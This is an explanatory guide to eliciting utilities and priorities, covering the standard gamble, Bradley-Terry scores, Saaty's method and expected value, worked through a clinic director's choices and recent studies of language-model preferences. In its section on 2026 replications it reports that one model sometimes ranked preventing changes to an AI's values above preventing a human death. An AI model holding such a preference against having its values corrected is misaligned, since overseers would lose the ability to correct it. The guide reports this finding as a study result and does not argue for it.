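A choice between two certain outcomes reveals only which one a person prefers. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with showing in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his idea, which underlies a method called the standard gamble.

Take three outcomes, with A the best, C the worst and B in between. The person chooses between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The questioner adjusts p until she has no preference. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, and she is indifferent when p is 70%, then

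utility of B = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) describes the medical version, in which A is living in full health for some years, B is living in a particular state of health for the same time, and C is immediate death.

For the clinic, let A be a successful vaccination campaign, B shorter waits and C safer computers. The assistant rated them 9, 6 and 5, which puts B a quarter of the way from C to A. If the director's own answer to the gamble is 70%, the ratings had the right order but the wrong spacing. Her answer means that going from C to B is worth 70% as much to her as going from C to A. Shorter waits aren't necessarily worth 70% as much as vaccinations, because C is set to zero only by convention.

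The method assumes that the person takes the probabilities at face value. If a model answers for the director, any errors in how it handles probabilities carry over into the utilities. For example, if it treats a stated 70% as 60%, its indifference at 70% implies a utility of 0.6. If it answers only in multiples of five, a 70 could stand for anything from about 68 to 72. The order of the options can also affect its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four small models favoured an option because of its position in the prompt. When the models reasoned before choosing, this bias grew for all four, and for one it changed direction.

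Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* proposed a method that avoids the first problem but takes a few more questions. Suppose one grant pays the clinic $10,000 if the winter is mild and $5,000 if it is hard. A second grant pays nothing in a hard winter, and the director says it would have to pay $16,000 in a mild one to be equally attractive. The questioner then raises the first grant's mild-winter payment to $16,000 and asks again, and she answers $24,000. Both increases make up for the same loss of $5,000 in a hard winter, so the steps from $10,000 to $16,000 and from $16,000 to $24,000 have equal utility for her, however likely she thinks a mild winter is.

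### Predicting what a person prefers

Software agents increasingly use a model to estimate what a described person would pay for something, and then act on the estimate. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with one another. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for hotel room A and up to $220 for room B, and the rooms cost $200 and $150. Room A would leave her $100 better off, and room B $70. If the model is then asked directly what change in B's price would make the two offers equally good, it should answer with a cut of $30.

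They asked each of six models 300 questions of these two types, 15 times each, and found the set of dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the typical price. For hotels it was 18.9 to 44.9%, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the comparison is rough. Claude Opus 4.8's error on hotels was about $109, on an average price of about $550.

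The two types of question often gave significantly different values for the same pair of offers. In 2 to 12% of the comparisons, depending on the model, they clearly favoured opposite offers. An agent's choice could depend on how its programmer phrased the question. People are inconsistent about prices too. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study can't show whether models are less consistent than people, or which type of question comes closer to what the person wants.

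Other researchers do compare models with real people. They use "digital twins", which are models that receive one person's past answers and predict that person's answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 2,058 Americans, based on data that included economic choices and a pricing study. The twins were about 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives nearly identical figures, 71.7% and 87.7%. These imply that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%, which is a practical ceiling for any prediction.

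These scores don't show how much the twins learned about each individual. If 80% of the clinic's patients preferred vaccinations to shorter waits, a model that predicted "vaccinations" for everyone would be right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who preferred shorter waits. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in personality predictions. Many of the models predicted scores close to the typical person's, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

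Twins can also misjudge a whole group. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' average answers matched people's on only one of eight workplace preferences, flexibility. They overestimated how much people cared about sustainability, for instance, and underestimated how much they cared about career development. Khan and colleagues told models to answer 180 survey questions as people from a particular country would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.1 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, so another country's survey would still have been a better guide than the model. For the clinic, a short survey of its own patients would probably be more reliable than asking the assistant to guess their answers.

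### Utilities fitted to forced choices

If the director asks which project is worth more without saying to whom, the answer may show the model's own preference, meaning only a pattern in its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model pairs of these and made it answer "A" or "B", usually ten times per prompt and with the options in both orders.

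They fitted utilities to these choices with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the means and standard deviations that best match the observed choices.

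The choices were quite consistent, especially in more capable models. The researchers checked for cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better. The utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

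Mazeika and colleagues then used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, they fitted a curve for each country, with the utility of saving N lives equal to a ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^(difference in b / a)

So a difference in b of only 2.3 times a gives a ratio of ten to one. If the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. The order of two countries doesn't depend on this calculation, so it is more reliable than the ratio.

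### When the model can decline to choose

Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

Other models also often choose neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), every model always chose "Balanced" over a selfish or a generous option, so the researchers removed "Balanced".

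A model with a leaning may still give a neutral answer, because its training may have taught it to answer sensitive questions that way. But a forced choice can make a slight leaning look strong. Someone who barely prefers tea to coffee might still choose tea every time. A Thurstonian model fitted to those choices would show a large difference in utility, because it estimates the size of a difference from how consistent the choices are. The fitted numbers therefore measure how reliably the language model picks one outcome over another, which may differ from how much better it rates that outcome.

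### Replications and replies in 2026

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fit. So the basic finding that models choose consistently holds up, at least for questions in this format.

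In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that how a model ranks outcomes depends partly on what it is doing when it chooses between them. They had five models choose both in answer to bare questions and while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The rankings of 50 outcomes were very similar across these contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation is high partly because the outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, and changing the context does not reverse gaps that large.

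Exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the reader expected.

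Other evidence suggests that one set of utilities may be too simple even within a single context. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare jokes, people in traffic dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles were more common than a single ranking with random noise would allow. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better.

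Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several sets of values, learned from many authors. But some models' answers about half-lives also took several rankings to describe, even though only one order is correct, so part of the pattern may come from inconsistent guessing. These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the new study used models smaller than the largest in Mazeika's study, and the items within each task were more alike, which makes contradictions more likely.

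Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities predict anything besides choices. They asked models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked high beat entries written for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to try harder produced the better entry 77% of the time. They may have given little weight to a promise in a prompt, but the result is a reason not to treat the fitted utilities as goals.

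### Which value figures deserve decimals

Forecasts of measurable consequences can have as many digits as their track record supports. If the assistant's past forecasts of sick days were off by about 30 on average, "about 120 days" is reasonable and "123.4 days" is false precision. The director can also add amounts of money or time and say that one is twice another.

The director can state her own utility from a standard gamble to one decimal place. To check whether a second is justified, she can repeat the gamble a week later without looking at her first answer. Answers of 70% and then 62% would not justify it. An assistant's estimate of her utilities warrants less trust and is useful only as a draft ranking for her to correct. For dollar values, she can ask both of Ford and colleagues' types of question and treat two options as tied if the answers favour different ones.

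The model's own preferences support only a rough order, and only between outcomes that are far apart. Anyone who reports them should also state the context and whether the model could decline to choose. The assistant's 9, 6 and 5 count as its own preferences because the director's prompt didn't mention anyone else's. She can keep the order as a suggestion, delete the numbers, and ask her board and patients to compare the projects themselves.

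## Pairwise comparisons and priorities across goals

In a pairwise comparison, someone chooses which of two items they prefer, or which they think is more likely or more important. A board member who can't say whether shorter waiting times deserve a 6 or a 7 can often say whether she prefers them to safer computers. The director can put such questions to her board, her patients or the assistant. Each answer records only a win for one item and a loss for the other, so the director needs a way to turn the answers into a ranking.

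### From wins to scores

Mazeika and colleagues used a version of the bell-curve model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each curve describes how an item's impression on the judge varies from moment to moment. If the board picks vaccinations over shorter waits 80% of the time, the average impressions are 0.84 units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions.

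In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method with a simpler formula. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a positive score s_i, and the probability of choosing i over j is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If vaccinations beat shorter waits in 8 of 10 votes, the best estimate of their score ratio is 4 to 1, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 4 and 1 mean the same as 40 and 10. If shorter waits also beat safer computers by 4 to 1, the model predicts that vaccinations will beat safer computers by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 95%, so the choice between the two models seldom matters. The director can check the prediction against real votes between vaccinations and safer computers. If vaccinations won only 70% of them, one score per project would not be enough to describe the board's choices.

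The ratio of 4 to 1 describes how often people choose vaccinations. It doesn't mean vaccinations are four times as valuable, because the ratio depends on how consistent the judge's choices are as well as on how much the items differ in value. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee, for example, may prefer tea only slightly.

Ten votes also leave a wide margin of error. With 8 wins in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a score ratio between 0.8 and 39.

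### When the answer never varies

If vaccinations win all ten votes, the model has no best estimate of the ratio, because a higher ratio always fits the votes better. A ratio of 100 to 1 fits better than 10 to 1, and 1,000 to 1 fits better still. Statistical software often avoids the problem by adding imaginary results, such as half a win for each side. Ten wins in ten then become 10.5 to 0.5, or 21 to 1, but a hundred wins in a hundred become 201 to 1, so the score depends on how many times the question was asked.

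Language models often give the same answer when a comparison is repeated. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using a list of 200 films. When the researchers repeated a question ten times at a temperature of zero, the models gave their most common answer 96% to 100% of the time on average. Three models never varied in 400 answers.

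A model's answers can still produce finite scores if they contain some contradictions between items. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Without imaginary results, a model that always answers from one fixed ranking fails this condition, so its answers reveal only the order of the items. To learn the distances between them, the director needs a question whose answer includes an amount, such as the standard gamble or the ratio questions described below.

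### How many questions it takes

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve projects make 66 pairs, which means 132 questions if the director asks about each pair in both orders, or 660 if the director also asks each question five times. Jee and Shaw's 200 films make 19,900 pairs, so they asked about a selection, with 4,000 comparisons per run. They began with broad coverage and then concentrated on films with similar scores, because comparing a clear favourite with a clear loser adds little information.

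Sorting needs fewer questions. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, can rank 12 projects with at most 33 comparisons. But it skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so it produces a ranking without contradictions even from a careless judge. The director should ask some of the skipped questions as a check. The same check applies to decision methods that build utilities from a model's comparisons, such as DeLLMa.

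### Order effects in close pairs

A model may choose a project because its description came first. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured this effect with six small models and 200 school texts. Teachers had already compared the texts by how easy they were for students to understand. The researchers asked the models the same question about pairs of texts, once in each order. The table shows how often four of the models picked the same text both times. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ranking, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

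| Model | All pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its answer in 78% of pairs when the order changed, always in favour of the text shown first. Yet its final ranking agreed with the teachers' about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did. This is because, in the Bradley-Terry model, two texts with nearly equal scores each win about half the time, so a reversal between them hardly affects the ranking. A reversal between texts with very different scores is a real error. Across the six models and two sets of texts, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs with very different scores, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

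The direction of order bias can depend on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's answers about school texts conflicted, it favoured the first text 97% of the time. When it compared student essays for quality, it favoured the first only 3% of the time. Asking in both orders and treating conflicting answers as a tie is therefore safer than applying a fixed correction for order.

These results are more reassuring about whole rankings than about single decisions. If the clinic can fund four of 12 projects, the most important comparison is between the fourth and fifth, which are likely to be close. If the assistant rates them as tied, it can't settle the choice.

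### Cycles and several rankings

A model's choices form a cycle if it ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8 to 12.7% of the sets of three films they could check, depending on the model. Random answers would give 25%. Brocai and Becker found virtually no cycles. One likely reason for the difference is that Brocai and Becker counted conflicting answers as ties, while Jee and Shaw showed each pair in a random order and counted every answer as a win. Some of Jee and Shaw's cycles may therefore come from the order in which the films were shown.

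The models often rated A and B equal, and B and C equal, but then picked A over C. This needn't be a mistake. Suppose three projects would prevent 108, 104 and 100 days of illness, and a judge can't detect differences smaller than five days. She will rate the first and second projects equal, and the second and third equal, but still see that the first prevents more illness than the third.

Other contradictions are harder to explain as noise. If a judge picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, she should pick A over C at least 80% of the time under both the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest Thurstone model. Chawla and colleagues used this rule to show that a single ranking with random noise didn't fit the choices of the language models they tested. The violations remained when they held the prompt wording and option order fixed.

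Some of these violations came from persistent confusion about particular items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, its answers fitted a mixture of rankings. Two rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st, so an average would match neither position. For some models and tasks, one ranking was enough. One ranking fitted Gemma 4 31B's answers to moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, for example, while human answers to similar dilemmas needed about three. Chawla and colleagues caution that they have no independent evidence for the separate rankings, and that noise shared between comparisons could produce similar patterns.

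A single set of scores can still be a useful approximation. Jee and Shaw's scores predicted 69 to 83% of held-out choices, which was 82 to 90% of the best accuracy possible given how consistently the models chose.

### Comparing two items or scoring one at a time

Comparing two items side by side can exaggerate differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models from 2024. They recorded which of two chat replies each model judged better, then told another model to rewrite the losing reply in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone without changing its content. The rewritten reply then won about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but it overtook the other reply only 9% of the time when the models scored each reply separately from 1 to 7.

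Part of that gap comes from the coarseness of the scores. A judge that gives every reply a 6 will never change its verdict when the tone changes. In another test, where both replies followed all the formatting instructions, separate scoring gave them equal marks in 85 to 93% of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7%. Equal marks were correct in that test because the replies were equally good by design, but they would not help separate replies that differed in quality.

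The strongest evidence for separate scoring is therefore a test on replies of unequal quality, in which one reply followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three. Both formats generally identified the better reply. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse reply more assertive, pairwise judging became much less accurate, especially if that reply broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

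For the clinic, separate scoring is better for checking projects against a clear standard, such as whether a plan names a budget, a deadline and a person in charge. It is also better when managers have written their own proposals, because a confident writer could win comparisons on tone. Pairwise comparison is more useful when there is no clear standard, or when separate scores bunch together at 7 and 8. It works best if someone first rewrites all the descriptions in the same plain form. The director can combine the two methods by scoring all 12 projects and then comparing only those near the funding line. Five such projects make 10 pairs, or 20 questions if each pair is presented in both orders.

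### Why some questions must cross between goals

Suppose the clinic has three health projects and three security projects, and the board compares projects only within each group. The health projects get Bradley-Terry scores of 9, 3 and 1, and the security projects get 4, 2 and 1. These scores shouldn't be merged into one list, because multiplying all three security scores by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice within the group unchanged. Multiplying them by 10 would rank every security project above every health project, and multiplying them by 0.1 would rank them all below. More comparisons within the groups can't determine which multiplier is right.

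Comparing items from different groups can put all the items on one scale. The table shows the combined scores if the firewall wins 8 of 10 votes against blood-pressure checks, and if it wins only 2 of 10.

| Project | Score within its group | Firewall wins 8 of 10 | Firewall wins 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Blood-pressure checks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop-smoking class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
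| Off-site backups | 4 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Firewall | 2 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Password training | 1 | 6 | 0.375 |

In the first case, the firewall must score 12, four times as much as blood-pressure checks, so the multiplier is 6. Backups come first and vaccinations third. In the second case, those two swap places.

Relying on one such question is risky, because any error in it shifts the values of all three security projects together. Eight wins in ten are compatible with any ratio from 0.8 to 39, which would put backups between 4.8 and 234, so the board couldn't be sure whether backups beat vaccinations. The director should ask about several of the nine possible pairs across the two groups, including some she expects the security project to win and some she expects it to lose, because the multiplier would have no upper limit if the security projects won every comparison.

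### When goals have no common measure

Some people doubt that a right multiplier exists. Philosophers call two options incommensurable, or incomparable, if neither is better and they are not equally good. A common test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the director can't choose between the vaccination campaign and the computer upgrade, and a donor then offers an extra $200 for the campaign. If the two options had been equally good, the $200 should make the campaign the better choice. If she still can't choose, they probably weren't equal.

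Another explanation is that one project is better and she doesn't know which. The test can't distinguish this from true incommensurability. But it can help explain an even split. If a judge picks each project five times out of ten, their Bradley-Terry scores are equal, whether she finds them equally good or is choosing at random because she has no basis for comparison. If the judge is a language model, order effects may also cause the even split. Asking again with one project slightly improved, in both orders, helps separate these cases.

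The clinic has to spend its money on something even if its goals can't be measured on a common scale. In that case, the board chooses, as a matter of policy, the rate at which to trade one goal against another, and it can't discover that rate by asking an assistant more questions.

Choices between goals also depend heavily on which attribute the prompt emphasizes. When Jee and Shaw asked four models which film they preferred, liked more or found closer to their taste, the rankings agreed well, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When they asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings dropped to about 0.3. Similarly, a director who asks which project is "better" may get a different ranking from one who asks which project patients would choose.

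A question's wording can favour one side even when the criterion stays the same. The forum post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* describes a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for questions worded in favour of one of the two values being compared. The resulting rankings only sometimes predicted the language models' behaviour in other tests.

A cycle may mean that the assistant changed its criterion from one question to the next. Suppose it picks vaccinations over shorter waits to reduce illness, shorter waits over safer computers to improve patients' daily experience, and safer computers over vaccinations to reduce legal risk. Each choice is reasonable by its own criterion. If each project wins equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, which would wrongly suggest that the assistant sees no difference between them. The director can ask all three questions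 again, naming the same criterion in each. If the cycle disappears, she should collect a separate ranking for each criterion and decide openly how to combine them.

### Weights that the director sets

The simplest way to combine goals is to give each one a weight. The director scores every project from 0 to 100 on each goal, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds the results. But a weight has no clear meaning until she knows what range of outcomes the scores cover. If she knows only that health matters more than waiting times, she can't tell whether one day of illness outweighs a thousand hours in the waiting room.

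Suppose the vaccination campaign would prevent 120 days of illness and save no waiting time, while the waiting-time project would prevent 20 days of illness and save 3,000 hours of waiting. The director should ask herself how much the step from 20 to 120 days is worth compared with the step from 0 to 3,000 hours. If she gives the health step 100 points and the waiting step 60, the weights are 62.5% for health and 37.5% for waiting. Her points imply that preventing one day of illness is worth saving 50 hours of waiting, and she can check whether that seems right.

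The weights apply only to those ranges. If someone adds a regional campaign that would prevent 220 days of illness, the health scale runs from 20 to 220 days, and the original campaign, at 120 days, drops from a health score of 100 to 50. If the director keeps the old weights, the original campaign's total falls from 62.5 to 31.25, below the 37.5 for shorter waits. This reverses the order of the two original projects, though neither has changed. Under the old weights, a day of illness now counts for only 25 hours. To keep her original rate of 50, the director must raise the weight on health to about 77%.

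### Saaty's analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives the weights from pairwise comparisons. The person rates how much more important one goal is than another, from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. For example, the director might rate health 3 against waiting times and 5 against security, and waiting times 2 against security. Each reversed comparison gets the reciprocal, such as 1/3 for waiting times against health.

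With three goals, the weights are proportional to the geometric mean of each goal's ratings, including a 1 for the comparison with itself:

- **Health:** ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47, or 65% of the total
- **Waiting times:** ∛(1/3 × 1 × 2) = 0.87, or 23%
- **Security:** ∛(1/5 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.46, or 12%

For more than three goals, Saaty used the principal eigenvector of the table of ratings, which gives the same weights for three. He then compared the projects within each goal the same way.

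The method includes a test for contradictions. If health is 3 times as important as waiting times, and waiting times are 2 times as important as security, health should be 6 times as important as security. The director said 5. Saaty measured such discrepancies with the largest eigenvalue λ of the table, which equals the number of goals n when the ratings fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise:

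consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for random ratings, which is about 0.58 for three goals. As a rule of thumb, Saaty accepts ratios up to 0.10. The director's λ is 3.004 and her ratio is 0.003, well below that limit. If she had rated security 2 against health, her ratings would have formed a cycle and the ratio would have been 0.63.

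The test can pass inconsistent ratings and fail someone whose views are perfectly consistent. If she rated health against security at 3, half of what her other answers imply, she would still pass with a consistency ratio of 0.05. If she instead considered health 5 times as important as waiting times, and waiting times 5 times as important as security, her rating for health against security should be 25, but the scale stops at 9. Giving a 9 would produce a ratio of 0.101, and she would narrowly fail.

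Passing this check shows only that the ratings are consistent with one another. If a language model supplies them, the director should ask each question in a separate chat, as in the coherence tests on probabilities. Asking how much more important health is than waiting times leaves out how much of each is at stake, just as careless weighting does. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that in Saaty's original version of the method, adding a copy of an existing option could reverse the order of other options. This could happen because the scores under each goal had to add up to 1, so each new option changed the scores of the rest.

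### Ratios to a common reference

A person can also state directly how many times as valuable one item is as another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 documents this way. The documents ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app sorted them and asked the researchers for a ratio at each comparison. Sempere then gave one paper a value of 1 and expressed the others relative to it.

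Several chains of comparisons can connect an item to the reference item. In one illustration, three chains give values of 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, and the combined estimate is their geometric mean, about 31.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher rated his most valuable document about 100,000 times as valuable as his least valuable. For another, the ratio was about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40 million to one.

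Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers along a chain of four documents implied that the last was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the first, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. The best estimate depends on how one reconciles these answers. The geometric mean of 400 and 33 is 115. A commenter on the post suggested placing all the items on a logarithmic scale and minimizing the squared errors. For these four answers alone, that method gives about 62, because it spreads the discrepancy equally over all four.

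Each researcher spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant. One of them, Gavin Leech, defended very large ratios in the comments. If a document has 100,000 times fewer readers than another, concerns a question 1,000 times less important and makes 1,000 times fewer new points, the factors multiply to 100 billion. The calculation is valid if the factors are roughly right and independent, but their errors multiply too. In a follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere recommends slower methods for important decisions, such as modelling how each project would have an effect.

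Ratio questions also need a true zero. "Three times as valuable" makes sense for the clinic if it means three times as much improvement over doing nothing. The ratio stops making sense if a project might do harm or have no effect.

*Relative value functions*, a post from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, recommends giving a range for the ratio between two items' values. The range can be narrow when the items are of the same kind and very wide when they are not. In the post's example, $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as $1, and a 0.005% risk of death is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as a 0.001% risk, but avoiding a 0.001% risk of death might be worth from $10 to $100,000.

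Converting everything into a single unit would hide the narrow ranges of some direct comparisons. If $1 buys between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, $5 buys between 0.005 and 500. Someone who saw only those two ranges might think $1 had a fair chance of being worth more than $5. Recording that $5 is worth 5 times as much as $1 avoids that mistake, because the uncertainty about what money buys affects both amounts equally. Ratios also let two teams estimate separate lists and join them later, as long as some items appear on both.

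The clinic's board members may disagree widely about how many hours of waiting equal a day of illness and still agree on which project to choose. The vaccination campaign prevents 100 more days of illness than the waiting-time project, which saves 3,000 more hours of waiting, so the campaign is the better choice if a day of illness is worth more than 30 hours of waiting. If the members' answers range from 40 to 400 hours, they all favour the campaign despite the tenfold difference. If the answers range from 10 to 100, the members favour different projects and should explain their reasons to one another before they vote.

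## Combining probabilities and values into a decision

Once the board has agreed what each project would be worth if it succeeded, the director can multiply that value by the chance of success and fund the project with the highest product. But the errors in the two figures also multiply, so the ranking can be much less certain than it looks.

### How errors combine

Suppose the assistant overstates both a project's chance of success and its worth by 20%. The product is then 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one figure is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors nearly cancel. For independent errors, the typical size of the combined error is roughly the square root of the summed squares, so errors of 30% and 40% give about 50%:

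√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

The errors may not be independent. An assistant that has just read an enthusiastic proposal could easily overstate both a project's chance of success and its value. But an error that scales every project's estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. For example, if the board's values are all twice what they should be, every product of probability and value doubles.

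Picking the highest product introduces a further bias. Suppose ten projects are all truly worth 10 units, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will average 14.6, so the project the director picks will fall short of its estimate by 4.6 units on average, even though none of the estimates was biased. She can reduce this effect by moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and moving the noisier ones further.

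### Three proposals with rough figures

The clinic has received three new proposals that cost $5,000 each, and its budget covers only one. The table gives the assistant's probability bands and the board's estimates of worth in thousands of dollars. A project that fails is worth nothing.

| Proposal | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: online booking | Likely, 55 to 80% | 10 to 20 | 5.5 to 16 |
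| B: home visits | Unlikely, 20 to 45% | 30 to 60 | 6 to 27 |
| C: exercise app | Very unlikely, 5 to 20% | 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 4 |

The director can drop C because even its highest expected value is below its cost and below the lowest expected values for A and B. The ranges for A and B overlap from 6 to 16, so the director can't tell from the bands which is better.

If she asks for exact figures instead, the assistant might give A a 68% chance and a value of 14, and B a 31% chance and a value of 31. The products are 9.52 and 9.61, so B seems better. But lowering B's chance from 31% to 30.7% would erase its lead. If each product has a typical error of 20%, the option with a lead that small is actually better only about 51% of the time. Asking again may well produce the same order even if it is wrong, because a model can repeat the same error.

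Correcting the assistant's overconfidence matters far more than the second decimal of its probabilities. The log-odds correction fitted to the clinic's past forecasts, with b = 0.6, changes 68% to 61% and 31% to 38%. Multiplying the corrected probabilities by the values gives 8.6 for A and 11.8 for B.

### Which figure to refine first

B is also ahead, by 14.6 to 10.1, when all four figures are set to the midpoints of their ranges. To decide which figure to investigate, the director can change one at a time, keep the other three at their midpoints, and see at what value A would overtake B.

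| Figure | Plausible range | A overtakes B if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance | 55 to 80% | above 97.5% |
| A's worth | 10 to 20 | above 21.7 |
| B's chance | 20 to 45% | below 22.5% |
| B's worth | 30 to 60 | below 31.2 |

Learning more about either of A's figures alone could not change the choice. B's chance is the best figure to check first, because more of its range lies beyond the point where the choice would change. The director could look up how often home-visit schemes have worked at similar clinics. The table also shows why the exact figures nearly tied, since a worth of 31 is almost the lowest the board considered plausible for B.

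She shouldn't spend much on the search. If all values within the four ranges are equally likely and the figures are independent, B has the higher expected value about 81% of the time. Knowing all four figures exactly would then improve her choice by only about $400 on average. B will probably fail, since its chance of success is below 50%, but that would not show that she chose badly.

### Rare events with large stakes

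Bands worked well for dropping C, but they can be too wide for rare events, as in the earlier example of the $2,000 lock. A band labelled "under 5%" includes both 4% and 0.1%. Suppose a ransomware attack would cost the clinic $1 million, and a $10,000 backup system would prevent the whole loss. The system is worth buying if the probability of an attack is 4% but not if it is 0.1%, and a director who used the band's midpoint, 2.5%, would buy it in both cases.

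To decide, she only needs to know whether the true chance is above or below 1%, the break-even point. If 2 of 1,000 similar clinics suffered such an attack last year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. That is a thirtyfold range, but all of it is below 1%, so she can decline the system.

A larger estimate of the loss could make the decision uncertain again. If the attack would also close the clinic, the board might consider it as bad as losing $10 million. The break-even chance would then be 0.1%, which is inside the interval. For rare events, the size of the loss is therefore worth checking as carefully as the probability.

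### Why multiplying ranks can reverse the order

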